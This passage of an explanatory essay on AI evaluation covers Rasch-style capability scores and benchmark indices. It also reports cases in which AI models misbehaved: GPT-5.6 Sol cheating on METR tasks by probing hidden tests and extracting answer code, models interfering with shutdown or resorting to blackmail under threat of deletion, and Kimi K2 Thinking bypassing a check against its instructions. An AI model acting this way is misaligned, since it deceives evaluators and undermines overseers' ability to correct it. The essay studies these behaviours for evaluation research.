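People also tend to read too much into a correct definition. Teachers usually assume that a student who can explain what a haiku is understands haikus. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains when this assumption is justified. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways, so a few well-chosen questions will expose a misunderstanding. For example, someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will make the same mistake in every haiku.

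Mancoridis and colleagues call a set of questions a *keystone* if any person who answers them all correctly must understand the concept correctly, and no smaller set guarantees this. A good exam contains such a set. The exam also works for a language model if the model's possible misunderstandings are the same as people's. If a model can misunderstand the concept in ways that no person does, it may pass the exam and still have the concept wrong, which they call *potemkin understanding*, after the fake villages.

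*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* tested whether models that can define a concept can also use it. Seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. Whenever a model defined a concept correctly, the paper tested whether it could recognise examples of the concept, write new ones and edit existing ones. The models failed 40% of the time on both writing and editing. The paper reports a failure rate of 55% for recognising examples, but on a scale where guessing counts as 100%, so the models gave the wrong answer about 27% of the time. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly judged that the word didn't rhyme.

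A critical post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that students also memorise definitions they can't use, and that the study had no human comparison group. This is a good objection to the claim that no person would give that combination of answers, but it doesn't affect the simpler finding that a correct definition was a poor guide to whether these models could use the concept. The post also halves all three failure rates to undo the rescaling, although Mancoridis and colleagues describe rescaling only the recognition task.

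To address the objection that one definition is too easy a test, the paper also includes a version with several recognition questions added to the keystone. Models that passed this longer test did only slightly better on ten further questions. But the standard was strict, because a model had to answer all ten correctly, and one that gets each question right 90% of the time would do that only about 35% of the time.

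As with any failed test, a model may misapply a concept for reasons other than a lack of understanding. Mancoridis and colleagues looked for more direct evidence by asking each model whether examples it had just written were valid. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, while o3-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, did so less than 2% of the time. The models date from early 2025 or before, and the rates for these two differ so much that they are a poor guide to newer models.

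### Cheating and the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol

Sometimes a model passes a test without doing the task. In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or by using a strategy the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests its final program had to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

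METR calculated Sol's 50% time horizon in three ways:

| How METR counted the cheated attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The lowest figure is a long working day and the highest is nearly seven working weeks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. If cheating counted as success, Sol would be far ahead of both.

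Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at long tasks. It solves 30 honestly, fails 30 honestly and cheats on 40. Its success rate is 30% if the cheated attempts count as failures, 50% if they are left out, and 70% if they count as successes. Someone who uses these figures to estimate how often the model would succeed without cheating is assuming that it would have solved none, half or all of those 40 tasks, which nobody observed. Leaving out the cheated attempts will overestimate the model's success rate without cheating if it cheats mainly when it is stuck.

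For Sol, leaving out the cheated attempts also removed all the data on several of the long tasks that matter most for a long horizon. Only five of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores from OpenAI to judge that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. OpenAI had the right to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

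METR's usual rule is reasonable for measuring how often the model did what the task asked. But it can understate capability, just as counting refusals as failures can, because a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task without cheating. The 11.3-hour figure could still be too high, since any cheating that METR missed counted as success. Cheating also takes skill, and a model that can find hidden source code has shown a capability that a security team would want to know about, even though METR's tasks weren't designed to measure it.

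METR believes that the prompts in its harness and the exact wording of the tasks can influence how often a model cheats too, so treating the rate as a fixed trait of Sol would be the first error. We also can't tell from the number of cheated attempts why Sol cheated.

### Unexpected methods and the ascription fallacy

As Millière and Rathkopf argue, a model with a sound method of its own has the capability, even if the method is not a human one. But that capability is no reason to assume that the model works the way a person does.

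Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) call this mistake the *ascription fallacy* in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*. Someone commits it when they conclude that an AI system works like a person because it performs like one, and then explain its output with theories of the human mind. It is a case of the second error in which the supposed cause is a human mental process.

Their main example is Centaur, a language model further trained on more than ten million decisions by participants in 160 psychological experiments. Centaur predicts people's choices well in many kinds of experiment, and its makers present it as a step towards a unified theory of human cognition. They also report that its internal activity became more similar to human brain activity after the extra training.

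Da Pelo and colleagues reply that Centaur was trained to match human choices, so its choices should match people's well, however it works inside. Very different mechanisms can produce the same choices. The similarity to brain activity is a correlation that could arise because the model and the people were responding to the same tasks.

They also tested five other language models on one of the tasks that Centaur's makers had relied on. They gave each model a description of the task, without training it on the human data, and measured how well it predicted 300 human decisions. The score is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the choice the person actually made, so lower is better. A model that gives every actual choice a probability of 80% scores 0.22, and one that gives each of two options a probability of 50% scores 0.69. The other models came close to Centaur's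 reported score, and in some cases the difference was not statistically significant.

In the formula for passes, s₀ is nearly as high as s₁. If models without Centaur's special training predict people about as well, good predictions on this task are little reason to think the training gave Centaur a human-like mechanism. But the experiment doesn't show that Centaur lacks one. Centaur's defenders could answer that all these models learned from huge amounts of human writing and may have picked up some human ways of deciding. To test that, researchers would need evidence other than the choices. Da Pelo and colleagues suggest comparing the kinds of mistakes and the response times, and checking whether a system's internal structure meets the requirements of an established theory of cognition.

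### Block's lookup table

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that suggests no amount of behaviour could settle how a system produces its answers. Its programmers have written down every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour. Whenever a judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way as the current one and replies with the next line. For that hour, its programmers could make it as hard to tell from a person as they wished. Yet the machine only looks up replies, and Block argued that the only intelligence involved is the programmers' own. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it.

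Nobody could build this machine. If a judge types 300 words in the hour and has just two sensible choices for each, there are 2³⁰⁰ possible sequences, or about 10⁹⁰. The usual estimate for the number of atoms in the observable universe is around 10⁸⁰. This doesn't refute Block's claim about what intelligence is, which requires only that the machine be possible in principle. But an evaluator is testing a real model and can make use of the fact that its size is limited.

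For example, a model could get a perfect score on multiplying two-digit numbers by recall alone, but there are about 4 × 10¹⁹ pairs of ten-digit numbers. If a model with no calculator got 1,000 randomly chosen pairs right, its true success rate would almost certainly be above 99%. To reach that rate by recall, a model with a trillion parameters would have to store about 40 million products per parameter. That is far more than it could hold, so the evaluator could safely conclude that the model calculates.

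She still wouldn't know how it calculates. It might use long multiplication or some method that no school teaches. Its mistakes could narrow down the possibilities, for instance if they cluster where a person would have to carry a digit. But different mechanisms can produce the same mistakes, so she would eventually have to look inside the network.

Mondorf and colleagues examined the internal representations of models that solve ConceptARC puzzles. The representations of the puzzles grouped together mainly by what happens to the objects, such as recolouring, removing or moving them, and much more weakly by the concepts the puzzles were built around, such as "inside and outside". The scores alone could not have revealed this. The grouping doesn't prove that the models use these representations to solve the puzzles. Proving that would require altering the representations and checking whether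 the answers change.

Block's argument is therefore right as a point of logic, but evaluators can still use behaviour to rule out particular explanations, such as recall, if they know something about the system's limits and choose the test with those explanations in mind.

### Does the cause matter if the work gets done?

A buyer who only wants a model to do the job doesn't need to know how it works if her future tasks are like the tested ones. Mancoridis and colleagues accept this themselves. If a model gets 95% on a random sample of exam questions, it should get about 95% on another random sample of the same kind, whether or not it understands the subject.

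The skin-tumour system shows the limits of that guarantee. If a clinic puts a ruler in 90% of its photographs of malignant tumours and 10% of its photographs of benign ones, a system that relies only on the ruler will be right 90% of the time, as long as the clinic keeps using rulers this way. At a hospital that never uses rulers, the same system will classify every tumour as benign and miss every cancer. Yet its accuracy will rise to 95% if 95 out of 100 tumours there are benign.

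Memorised answers mislead a buyer in a similar way. If 60% of a benchmark's questions were in the training data, and the model gets all of those right and half of the others, it scores 80%. It would also score about 80% on another sample from the same benchmark, because the same share of questions would have been in the training data. But a company's own questions, which have never been online, are like the other 40%, so the company should expect the model to get only half of them right.

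When a model cheats, the objection doesn't apply even to the tested tasks, because the work didn't get done. A program that passes its tests because the model found out what they were may not work for the customer who ordered it.

The buyer has least reason to care what caused a model to pass when its method is sound but unusual. Even then, she may need to know where the method fails. People who supervise a junior colleague rely on a sense of which mistakes go together, and they stop checking the basics once the colleague can explain them. If a model can define a concept perfectly and still misapply it, a supervisor with the same habit will check the wrong things.

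It is also hard to decide whether future tasks resemble the tested ones. A ruler in a photograph of a tumour doesn't change the task for a doctor, but it does for the system that relies on rulers. Which differences matter depends on what the model responds to, and that is part of the mechanism the buyer hoped to ignore. She can largely avoid the question by testing the model on a random sample of her own work, judging whether the results are any good, and repeating the test when her work changes.

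## Capability scores offered as explanations

A buyer who asks why a model solved her mathematics problems may be told that it has high mathematical capability. If the only evidence for that capability is that the model solved those problems, the answer is only the outcome under a new name, presented as its own cause. This is a form of the second error. Molière mocked this kind of explanation in the seventeenth century.

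### Opium and its dormitive virtue

In Molière's *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673), examiners ask a medical candidate why opium makes people sleep. He replies that opium has a "dormitive virtue", whose nature is to make the senses drowsy. The examiners applaud and admit him to the profession.

In *A Dormitive Virtue Puzzle*, Taylor reviews philosophers' objections to this reply. One is that it is circular. If having a dormitive virtue just means reliably putting people to sleep, the candidate has repeated the question. John Locke thought all talk of faculties had this fault, since crediting digestion to a digestive faculty amounts to saying that something able to digest does the digesting. If the candidate insists instead that the virtue is a separate thing inside the opium, then it is mysterious, because all he knows about it is that it causes sleep. Other critics object that he leaves out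 the causal detail, such as how opium acts on the body.

Nicolas Malebranche, writing in the same period, complained that philosophers gave fire a separate faculty for each of its effects, such as drying and hardening. People do much the same when they credit a model with coding capability because of its score on a coding benchmark, and with legal capability because of its score on a legal one. This gives the model one capability per score and adds no information beyond the scores themselves.

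The candidate's answer does give some information. The philosopher David Lewis argues in *Causal Explanation* that to explain an event is to give some information about its causes, and that even a vague statement does this if it rules out some account of how the event came about. He imagines opium merchants who know that opium does nothing, and who secretly give a real sleeping drug to any patient they see take it. Saying that opium has a dormitive virtue rules out this story, because it implies that something about the opium itself causes the sleep.

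If an evaluator says that a model gets sums right because of its own arithmetical capability, they are denying that the results came from luck or from a harness that passes every sum to a calculator. Correct answers aren't evidence for that denial, because the calculator would have produced them too. To rule out the harness, the evaluator has to test the model without the calculator.

Taylor observes that most of the controversy is about the general claim that opium induces sleep because of its dormitive virtue. Explanations of particular differences are easier to accept, for instance that Laura fell asleep faster than Sarah because only Laura had taken opium, which has a dormitive virtue. Similarly, suppose a firm switches to a new model, redesigns its invoice form and hires a second checker in the same month, and then finds fewer mistakes in its invoices. The manager credits the new model's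 better arithmetic. If the new model had already scored higher than the old one on separate arithmetic tests, his explanation is informative because it picks out one of three changes, has some support apart from the invoices, and could turn out to be wrong.

One disposition can also help explain another. The multiplier described earlier gets about 1% of single-digit products wrong, which explains why it does much worse on eight-digit problems than on two-digit ones. This explanation isn't circular, because an evaluator can measure single-digit accuracy separately. But it doesn't explain why the model makes single-digit errors at all, which would require studying the network.

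### The Rasch model

Statisticians can estimate a capability in a way that does more than rename a score. *Item response theory* is a family of statistical models that psychologists and educational testers use to compare people who have answered different questions. The simplest of them, the *Rasch model*, gives each test-taker j an ability θⱼ and each question i a difficulty bᵢ. The probability that the test-taker answers the question correctly is:

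P(correct) = exp(θⱼ − bᵢ) / (1 + exp(θⱼ − bᵢ))

Here exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. For an AI system with an ability of 1 and a question with a difficulty of 0, the probability of success is 2.718 / 3.718, or about 73%. The same system has a 50% chance on a question with a difficulty of 1 and a 27% chance on one with a difficulty of 2. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7.

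The analyst estimates the unobserved abilities and difficulties by finding the values that best fit a table of right and wrong answers. If ten systems each answer 100 questions, the 1,000 results reduce to 110 numbers, one for each system and one for each question. If strong systems often missed questions that weak ones got right, no choice of 110 numbers would fit the table closely. The estimates also yield predictions. An analyst can estimate a system's ability from 99 of the questions and the last question's difficulty from the other nine systems' answers, then check whether the system does as well on that question as the formula implies.

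Voudouris and colleagues accept that such models are useful for prediction and comparison, but object to treating the estimated ability as a measurement of a capability when it rests only on the table of answers. A high difficulty means only that many systems failed the question, and a low ability only that a system failed questions that others tended to solve, so neither number can explain why the system failed.

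Two questions can also have the same estimated difficulty for unrelated reasons. One may need a long chain of steps and the other an obscure definition, and a developer improving the system would have to address the two failures differently. The estimate does not help anyone write a third question that is just as hard, either. Voudouris and colleagues add that the method fails on the tasks for which safety researchers most need it. If a task is too dangerous to set, or too hard for any person to mark, there are no results to estimate its difficulty from.

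They don't blame item response theory itself for these problems. Psychologists who study working memory sometimes ask people to memorise a list while dealing with distractors between the items. Theory predicts that when the distractors are themselves items from the list, the task will be harder if they appear in a different order from the list than if they appear in the same order. Researchers can therefore explain the difficulty before anyone takes the test, and use the statistics to make the measurement more precise. In AI evaluation, most analysts have no such theory and define difficulty by the failures themselves.

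### How a model's ability can change when the model doesn't

The Rasch formula uses only the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding the same amount to every ability and every difficulty does not change the probabilities. An analyst therefore has to choose where to put zero, such as at the average ability of the systems in the study.

Take three models, A, B and C, with abilities of 0, 1 and 2 on some starting scale. Their average is 1, so centring the scale moves them to −1, 0 and 1. Then a much stronger model, D, joins the study at 5 on the starting scale. The average rises to 2, and every model moves down:

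| Model | Starting scale | Centred on three models | Centred on four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| B | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 5 | (not yet tested) | 3 |

B's score has gone from 0 to −1, although B is unchanged and gives the same answers as before. Someone who makes the first error, reading the score as a property of B alone, will think that B got worse.

Voudouris and colleagues think this violates the basic requirement that a measurement of one system's disposition should not depend on which other systems were in the study. They think the risk is especially high in AI because studies include few systems and those systems tend to behave alike.

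A specialist in psychological measurement could reply that only the zero has moved, as it does when a surveyor measures heights from a new reference level. B is still one unit above A and one below C. The difficulties of the questions have shifted by the same amount, so a question that B had an even chance of answering correctly has moved from 0 to −1, and B still has an even chance. Under the Rasch model, the log-odds of success on a question of difficulty b are θ_B − b for B and θ_A − b for A, so the gap between them is θ_B − θ_A on every question.

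Testers can also fix the zero by using *anchor items*, questions that stay in every edition of a test and keep the same difficulty values. If B correctly answers 73% of the anchor items with a difficulty of 0, its ability is 1 regardless of which other models take the test.

This reply works as long as the Rasch model fits the data. The Rasch model doesn't fit the results for X and Y, the models in the earlier example about the mix of tasks. X solved 95% of two-step problems and 35% of six-step ones, while Y solved 80% and 60%. In log-odds, X is about 1.6 units above Y on two-step problems and about 1.0 below it on six-step problems. A tester would therefore rank X first using two-step problems as anchors, but Y first using six-step ones.

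The problems have no single difficulty either. Six-step problems are about 3.6 units harder than two-step problems for X but only about 1.0 harder for Y. An analyst's estimate of their difficulty would depend on whether most of the models in the study resembled X or Y, and no choice of zero would fix that. So the objection of Voudouris and colleagues matters little when only the zero shifts, which is harmless once people know about it, but it matters a lot when models have different strengths.

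### Reification and hypothetical constructs

Even when the model fits and the zero point stays fixed, an ability estimate is a number someone calculated from answers. Treating it as something inside the network that causes those answers may be an example of the *fallacy of reification*, which means treating an abstraction as a concrete thing. Burden cites the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, who wrote about the fallacy in 1925.

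Burden thinks evaluators can still use abstractions. Scientists routinely explain what they see with *hypothetical constructs*, factors that nobody can observe directly. He counts gravity, motivation and intelligence among them. People say that gravity pulls things down and point to an object's centre of mass, and neither habit does any harm.

Burden judges a construct mainly by whether people agree on what it means and whether the tests for it have construct validity. In AI, he puts particular weight on *predictive validity*, or how well a construct predicts future results. He also warns that a test can be valid for one kind of subject and useless for another. A dog would score zero on a written intelligence test, partly because it can't read, although dogs clearly have some intelligence.

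*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) makes this argument against giving language models tests of human intelligence or personality. Psychologists calibrated those tests on people, so interpreting a model's result as a level of human-like intelligence requires new evidence that the tests work for language models. Unlike the dog, a language model can read the questions, but there may be other problems, such as the model having seen them before.

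Burden's conditions are good reasons to use a construct, but a construct can predict well without being a cause. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but holding the needle still would not prevent the storm. Gravity works as an explanation partly because physicists know what it depends on. They can calculate how fast a hammer will fall on the Moon from the Moon's mass and radius. Someone who knows only that a model's mathematical ability is 1.4 can predict how the model will do on questions whose difficulty analysts have already estimated from other models' answers, but cannot work out how it will do on a new kind of problem.

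### One index for many benchmarks

Many people don't need to know why a model gets the results it does. An investor who wants to know how fast AI is improving, or a manager who has to shortlist models quickly, may be satisfied with a score that summarises some results and predicts others.

Such a number is possible because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. In people, too, scores on different kinds of mental test rise and fall together, which is why psychologists can summarise them as an IQ. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, took 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and fitted this formula to them:

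expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope, α, controls how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. If α is 1, this is equivalent to the Rasch formula, with whole benchmarks in place of single questions. Ho and colleagues chose the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, as the zero point. On their scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

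This allows comparisons between models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as results from other models link their benchmarks. It also helps track long-term trends, because most single benchmarks become too easy within a few years. GPT-2 and GPT-4 might both score zero on a very hard mathematics test, and two recent models might both score nearly 100% on WinoGrande, even when one is much better than the other.

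The index also predicts results that were not used to build it. When Ho and colleagues compared it with METR's time horizons, its capability scores accounted for about 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. The median for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data to compare was 62%. Six benchmarks did better than the index, but each shared at most 13 models with METR's data, and a close fit is easier to get with so few points. Ho and colleagues also extended the trend in the best models' capabilities from September 2024 to forecast the following year, and the forecast was slightly too low.

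Epoch AI, the research organisation where several of them work, publishes an updated version called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places every other model relative to those two. These two models work roughly like anchor items, so a strong new model can't lower every other model's score as D did.

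New results can still shift other models' scores slightly, even if nobody has retested those models. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that this happens because Epoch fits all the models and benchmarks together. It also says that a single score means nothing without others to compare it with. The difficulty values depend on the population too, because Epoch AI notes that they reflect what is hard for AI systems on average, not for people.

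The size of a gap on the index is harder to interpret than the order of the models. Epoch assigns the benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI the same difficulty but different slopes. A model that rises from 140 to 150 on the index should therefore improve from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, but from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the gaps also depend on the curve Epoch assumes. With a slope of 1, going from 27% to 50% on a benchmark counts as one unit of capability, while going from 50% to 88% counts as two. Other curves can fit the scores equally well but would space the models differently. The essay concedes that this would barely change the overall picture, since a model's ECI correlates at about 0.97 with its rank.

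The essay's bigger concern is that people design benchmarks to tell current models apart, so changes in the benchmarks may make progress appear to speed up or slow down. Ho and colleagues estimated that the best models' capabilities grew almost twice as fast after the spring of 2024 as before it. METR's time horizons seem to have sped up at around the same time, but the essay suggests that both results could come from the same flaw in measurement, in which case one wouldn't confirm the other. Ho and colleagues also found that when they tried their method on simulated data with no acceleration, it detected one 38% of the time on average.

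### What an index cannot explain

Epoch AI compares the ECI to an IQ test and says it is designed to capture a "broad, underlying capability". The fact that benchmark scores rise together doesn't establish that such a capability causes them, although this description makes that easy to assume. Something may still improve a model's results on every benchmark at once.

A company might double its budget every year and always spend part of the increase on programming exercises and part on legal texts. Each new model would be better at both programming and law, and the two scores would correlate almost perfectly, even if the network handled the two subjects by entirely separate means. One index would summarise the scores very well. To find out whether a shared ability exists, the company could train a model on extra programming exercises alone and see whether its legal scores also improve.

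A high index can also result from developers training their models to do well on particular benchmarks. Epoch sees some evidence that makers of openly available models do this more aggressively than others. If so, the index would overestimate those models' general capability.

A single number also leaves out each model's particular strengths. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified than its index predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Greg Burnham's analysis of nearly the same data, cited by Ho and colleagues, found that a second number accounted for much of what the first one missed. Models with a high second number were good at coding and poor at vision and mathematics. He called this profile "Claudiness" because it is common among Claude models.

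"Claudiness" and "general capability" both describe patterns in the scores, but "general capability" sounds much more like a cause. Nobody is likely to say that Claude codes well because of its Claudiness. Ho and colleagues do propose a cause for Claude's profile, which is that Anthropic may have concentrated on code more than on images, but they call the scores weak evidence for it. Information about how Anthropic trained the models would be better evidence.

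Epoch also calculates indices for particular subjects, using only the benchmarks in each subject. Its *Domain-specific ECI* gives the example of a model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155. The model scores on mathematics benchmarks as a model with a general index of 160 would. A journalist who writes that the model did well on those benchmarks because its mathematics index is 160 is only restating the result, since the index is calculated from those scores.

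The same index would be more informative if the model then did well in a new mathematics competition, because the index would come from questions other than the competition's and would make luck a less plausible explanation. It still wouldn't show whether the model worked the problems out or had seen similar ones.

The index doesn't explain its own trend either. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, the top ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training, according to Epoch AI. The new training is a plausible reason for the difference, but information about it comes from developers, not from the index, which Epoch calculates from benchmark scores alone. Ho and colleagues warn that their forecast doesn't account for what drives the trend. Progress could slow if developers can't keep increasing the computing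 power they use for training, or speed up if AI systems take over more of the research. A line through past scores would look the same in either case, so forecasters have to look at budgets, chips and research methods to judge which is more likely.

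## From what a model did to why it did it

People read bad behaviour much as they read good scores. Suppose a chatbot threatens an engineer during a safety test. A newspaper that calls the model a blackmailer makes the first error, because it infers a trait from one result. If the newspaper adds that the model wanted to survive, it also makes the second error by inferring a motive from the outcome.

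Both readings concern propensity, not capability. *Investigating models for misalignment*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), calls tests of whether models actually will misbehave *alignment evaluations*. Almost any chatbot can write a threat, so the important question is when it would do so again.

### Four claims about one incident

Suppose a company's agent deletes customer records it had instructions to keep. People who read the log could make any of four claims: it did this once, it does this under these conditions, it tends to do this, or it does this in pursuit of a goal. Each claim after the first needs evidence that the previous one doesn't.

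To show that the agent deleted the records once, the company needs only an accurate account of the incident. It should check that the records are gone and that the agent, not a colleague, deleted them. Even a true report of one incident can mislead people who don't know how hard someone searched for it. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic describes finding concerning behaviours by exploring many simulated deployments in which a failure could do harm. If a behaviour occurs in one conversation out of 10,000, an auditor who runs 10,000 conversations has a 63% chance of seeing it at least once. Such a rare behaviour can still matter, because a chatbot that holds a million conversations a day would produce it about 100 times daily. But the transcript of one incident looks the same whether the rate is one in 10,000 or one in two.

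To claim that the agent deletes the records under these conditions, the company has to rerun the task from the same starting point. If the agent deletes them in 30 of 100 runs, the true rate for that set-up is probably between 22% and 40%. The company also needs a comparison, such as the same task without an instruction it suspects of causing the behavior. Hopman and colleagues did this in a test where models facing deletion could resort to blackmail. When they removed an instruction to consider what the situation implied for the model's ability to keep pursuing its goals, Claude Opus 4.1's blackmail rate fell from 86% to 18%.

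A claim about what the agent tends to do covers conditions outside the test, so it needs results from other databases, other wordings and ordinary working days. Inferring it from the 30% alone is the first error. Alarming results make this error tempting because they usually come from scenarios that researchers have staged. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from a Washington think tank, describes how researchers give a model a goal and sensitive information, then add competing instructions or a threat of shutdown. It calls these stress tests, not ordinary interactions.

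Showing that the agent pursued a goal requires evidence that its behaviour depends on what would serve that goal. If the agent deleted the records to finish sooner, it should delete fewer when deletion saves no time, and it should take other shortcuts when it can. If it misread the instruction, the time saved should make no difference, and a clearer instruction should prevent the deletion. The deletion alone fits both explanations. Kroiz, Singh and colleagues note in *How to design environments for understanding model motives* that many motives could often lead to the same action.

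### Shutdown resistance

In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported that some models interfered with attempts to shut them down. Each model had to solve a series of maths problems, requesting them one at a time. Partway through, the model received a warning that its next request would shut down the machine it was running on. A model that allowed the shutdown could not finish its task.

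OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs even though Palisade had told it to allow it, and interfered more often without that instruction. Gemini 2.5 Pro interfered in 9 of 100 runs without the instruction. In later experiments with more models, including Grok 4 and GPT-5, the highest rate of interference was 97%. Clearer and more emphatic instructions lowered the rates, and prompts that suggested a threat to the model's survival also affected them. Oddly, models obeyed the instruction less often when Palisade put it in the system prompt, where developers give their standing instructions, than when it came from the user.

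Google DeepMind's interpretability team then built a similar test and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times on each of several versions:

| Version of the test | Runs in which Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Told in advance to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Told that allowing a shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| Told the same, and that a newer model will replace it on a wiped machine | 100% |
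| Priorities left unclear, but the shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

In the first row, the team counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, including an attempt to submit answers early, so 93% isn't the rate at which Gemini sabotaged its shutdown. Palisade counted only successful sabotage, and this difference in scoring probably explains much of the gap between 93% and Palisade's 9 in 100.

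Gemini was told in advance to allow a shutdown, but it still failed to comply immediately in 16% of runs. In its written reasoning for those runs, it always mentioned completing the task or saving its progress. The team concluded that the model was unsure which of two instructions took priority. The team then gave o3 and o4-mini the wording that had worked for Gemini, and neither tried to avoid shutdown in 500 runs.

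These results count against the idea that Gemini valued survival for its own sake. If it had, it should have resisted after the task as well, and resisted more when warned about its replacement. But the results don't rule out such a preference. Full compliance in 1,000 runs puts the true failure rate below about 0.3%, at 95% confidence, but only for that wording, and a clear instruction could have outweighed a weak preference. The team also left open the possibility of a mild one.

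Palisade had meanwhile clarified its own prompts, but some models still interfered. In the DeepMind team's test, Palisade's clarified prompts worked less well than the team's own, which the team took as further evidence that behaviour in this setting depends heavily on wording. That is a fair reading, but it also means that the claim that clear instructions stop the resistance applies only to particular instructions. A developer can't tell just by reading her instructions whether they are clear enough.

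Other researchers objected that the explanation DeepMind offered as harmless was what worried them. A shutdown makes almost any task harder to finish, so a model that pursues a task has a reason to avoid being shut down, whether or not it cares about itself. The idea that very different goals give reasons for the same intermediate steps is known as *instrumental convergence*, and these researchers saw Gemini's remarks about completing its task as an early example. They expected that developers could suppress each unwanted step with an explicit instruction, but doubted that developers could foresee every such step.

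A member of the DeepMind team replied that the source of the goal matters. If a model only adopts the goal in its instructions, developers can add an overriding rule, such as that the model must never do anything its creators would disapprove of if they fully understood it. Such a rule may fail if training has given the model a goal that it carries from one setting to the next. He compared the first kind of model to a powerful and dangerous tool and the second to a dangerous agent in its own right. The critics thought the distinction less important, since models that concluded anew in every conversation that they should keep running would pose much the same risk.

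The experiments can't settle that disagreement, because Gemini would be expected to resist in the original version and comply once the task is over whether it was unsure about priorities or determined to finish the task. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by making the priorities unambiguous and then raising the value of finishing. A model that was only unsure should keep complying, while one that weighs the task against the instruction should eventually resist.

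### Model forensics

Singh, Kroiz, Rajamanoharan, Nanda and colleagues have tried to turn this kind of investigation into a method, which they call *model forensics*. The group overlaps with the DeepMind team. Its paper *Model Incrimination* (2026) applies a two-step procedure in six test environments where models act in concerning ways. Investigators first read the model's chain of thought to form hypotheses about the cause, without assuming that this reasoning is faithful. Then they change the prompt or the environment and check whether the behaviour changes as each hypothesis predicts. Since nobody knows for certain why a model acted, the group relies on agreement between independent experiments.

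The group uses "motive" to mean a simple factor that helps explain a model's behaviour across many situations. It acknowledges that a model may have nothing as coherent as a human motive. For example, one part of the network might drive an action while another represents disapproval of it.

An earlier post, *Why did my model do that?* (Singh, Kroiz and colleagues, 2026), examines one case in detail. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, had to improve an email asking investors to fund a company. In the company's files it found a legal review showing that the main client, a government agency in Myanmar, used the product to surveil ethnic minorities. Kimi disclosed this in the email in 65% of runs. When the researchers replaced the review with a dull one, the rate fell to zero, so the surveillance content was necessary for the behaviour.

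They then changed one possible reason at a time. Removing the ethical content cut the disclosure rate from 65% to 35%. A statement that investors faced no risk cut it to 54%, and a section declaring the operations lawful cut it to 56%. Disclosure nearly stopped, at about 3%, only when they changed several of these together. Some causes had little visible effect until others were removed. Moving the client from Myanmar to Sweden lowered the rate only from 65% to 59% in the original version, but from 19% to 3% once the researchers had removed most of the other reasons.

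Kimi's disclosure rate also depended on who would receive the email: 88% for the company's board, 65% for investors, 29% for a reporter, 23% for a regulator and 11% for a landlord. Singh and colleagues infer that the recipient's financial stake matters, because a model motivated purely by ethics would disclose more evenly. The low rate for regulators, who could act on the surveillance, is good evidence against a purely ethical motive. But respect for confidentiality could produce a similar order, since a board, unlike a reporter, is entitled to see a private legal review. Testing an email to a former employee who still owns shares would help distinguish financial stake from confidentiality, because she has money at stake but no right to the document.

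A case involving another model, Kimi K2 Thinking, shows how a prediction can support a hypothesis. The model had to add an automatic check to some software and save its work, but the check found many old errors and blocked the save. In 13% of runs, the model got around the check without fixing all the errors, against its instructions. Its reasoning often mentioned that fixing them would take a lot of work. If the model was avoiding that work, it should get around the check less often when there were fewer errors, and the researchers found that it did. They also considered whether the model mistakenly believed that it should leave the errors alone. If so, it should sometimes have recommended this when asked about the situation as an outside observer, but it never did.

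*Model Incrimination* concludes that Kimi K2 Thinking has a real disposition to choose actions that take less effort. It was harder to establish whether the model believed it was going against the user's wishes. The researchers found no sign that it did, but they put little trust in this result because a confusing test could have hidden such a belief.

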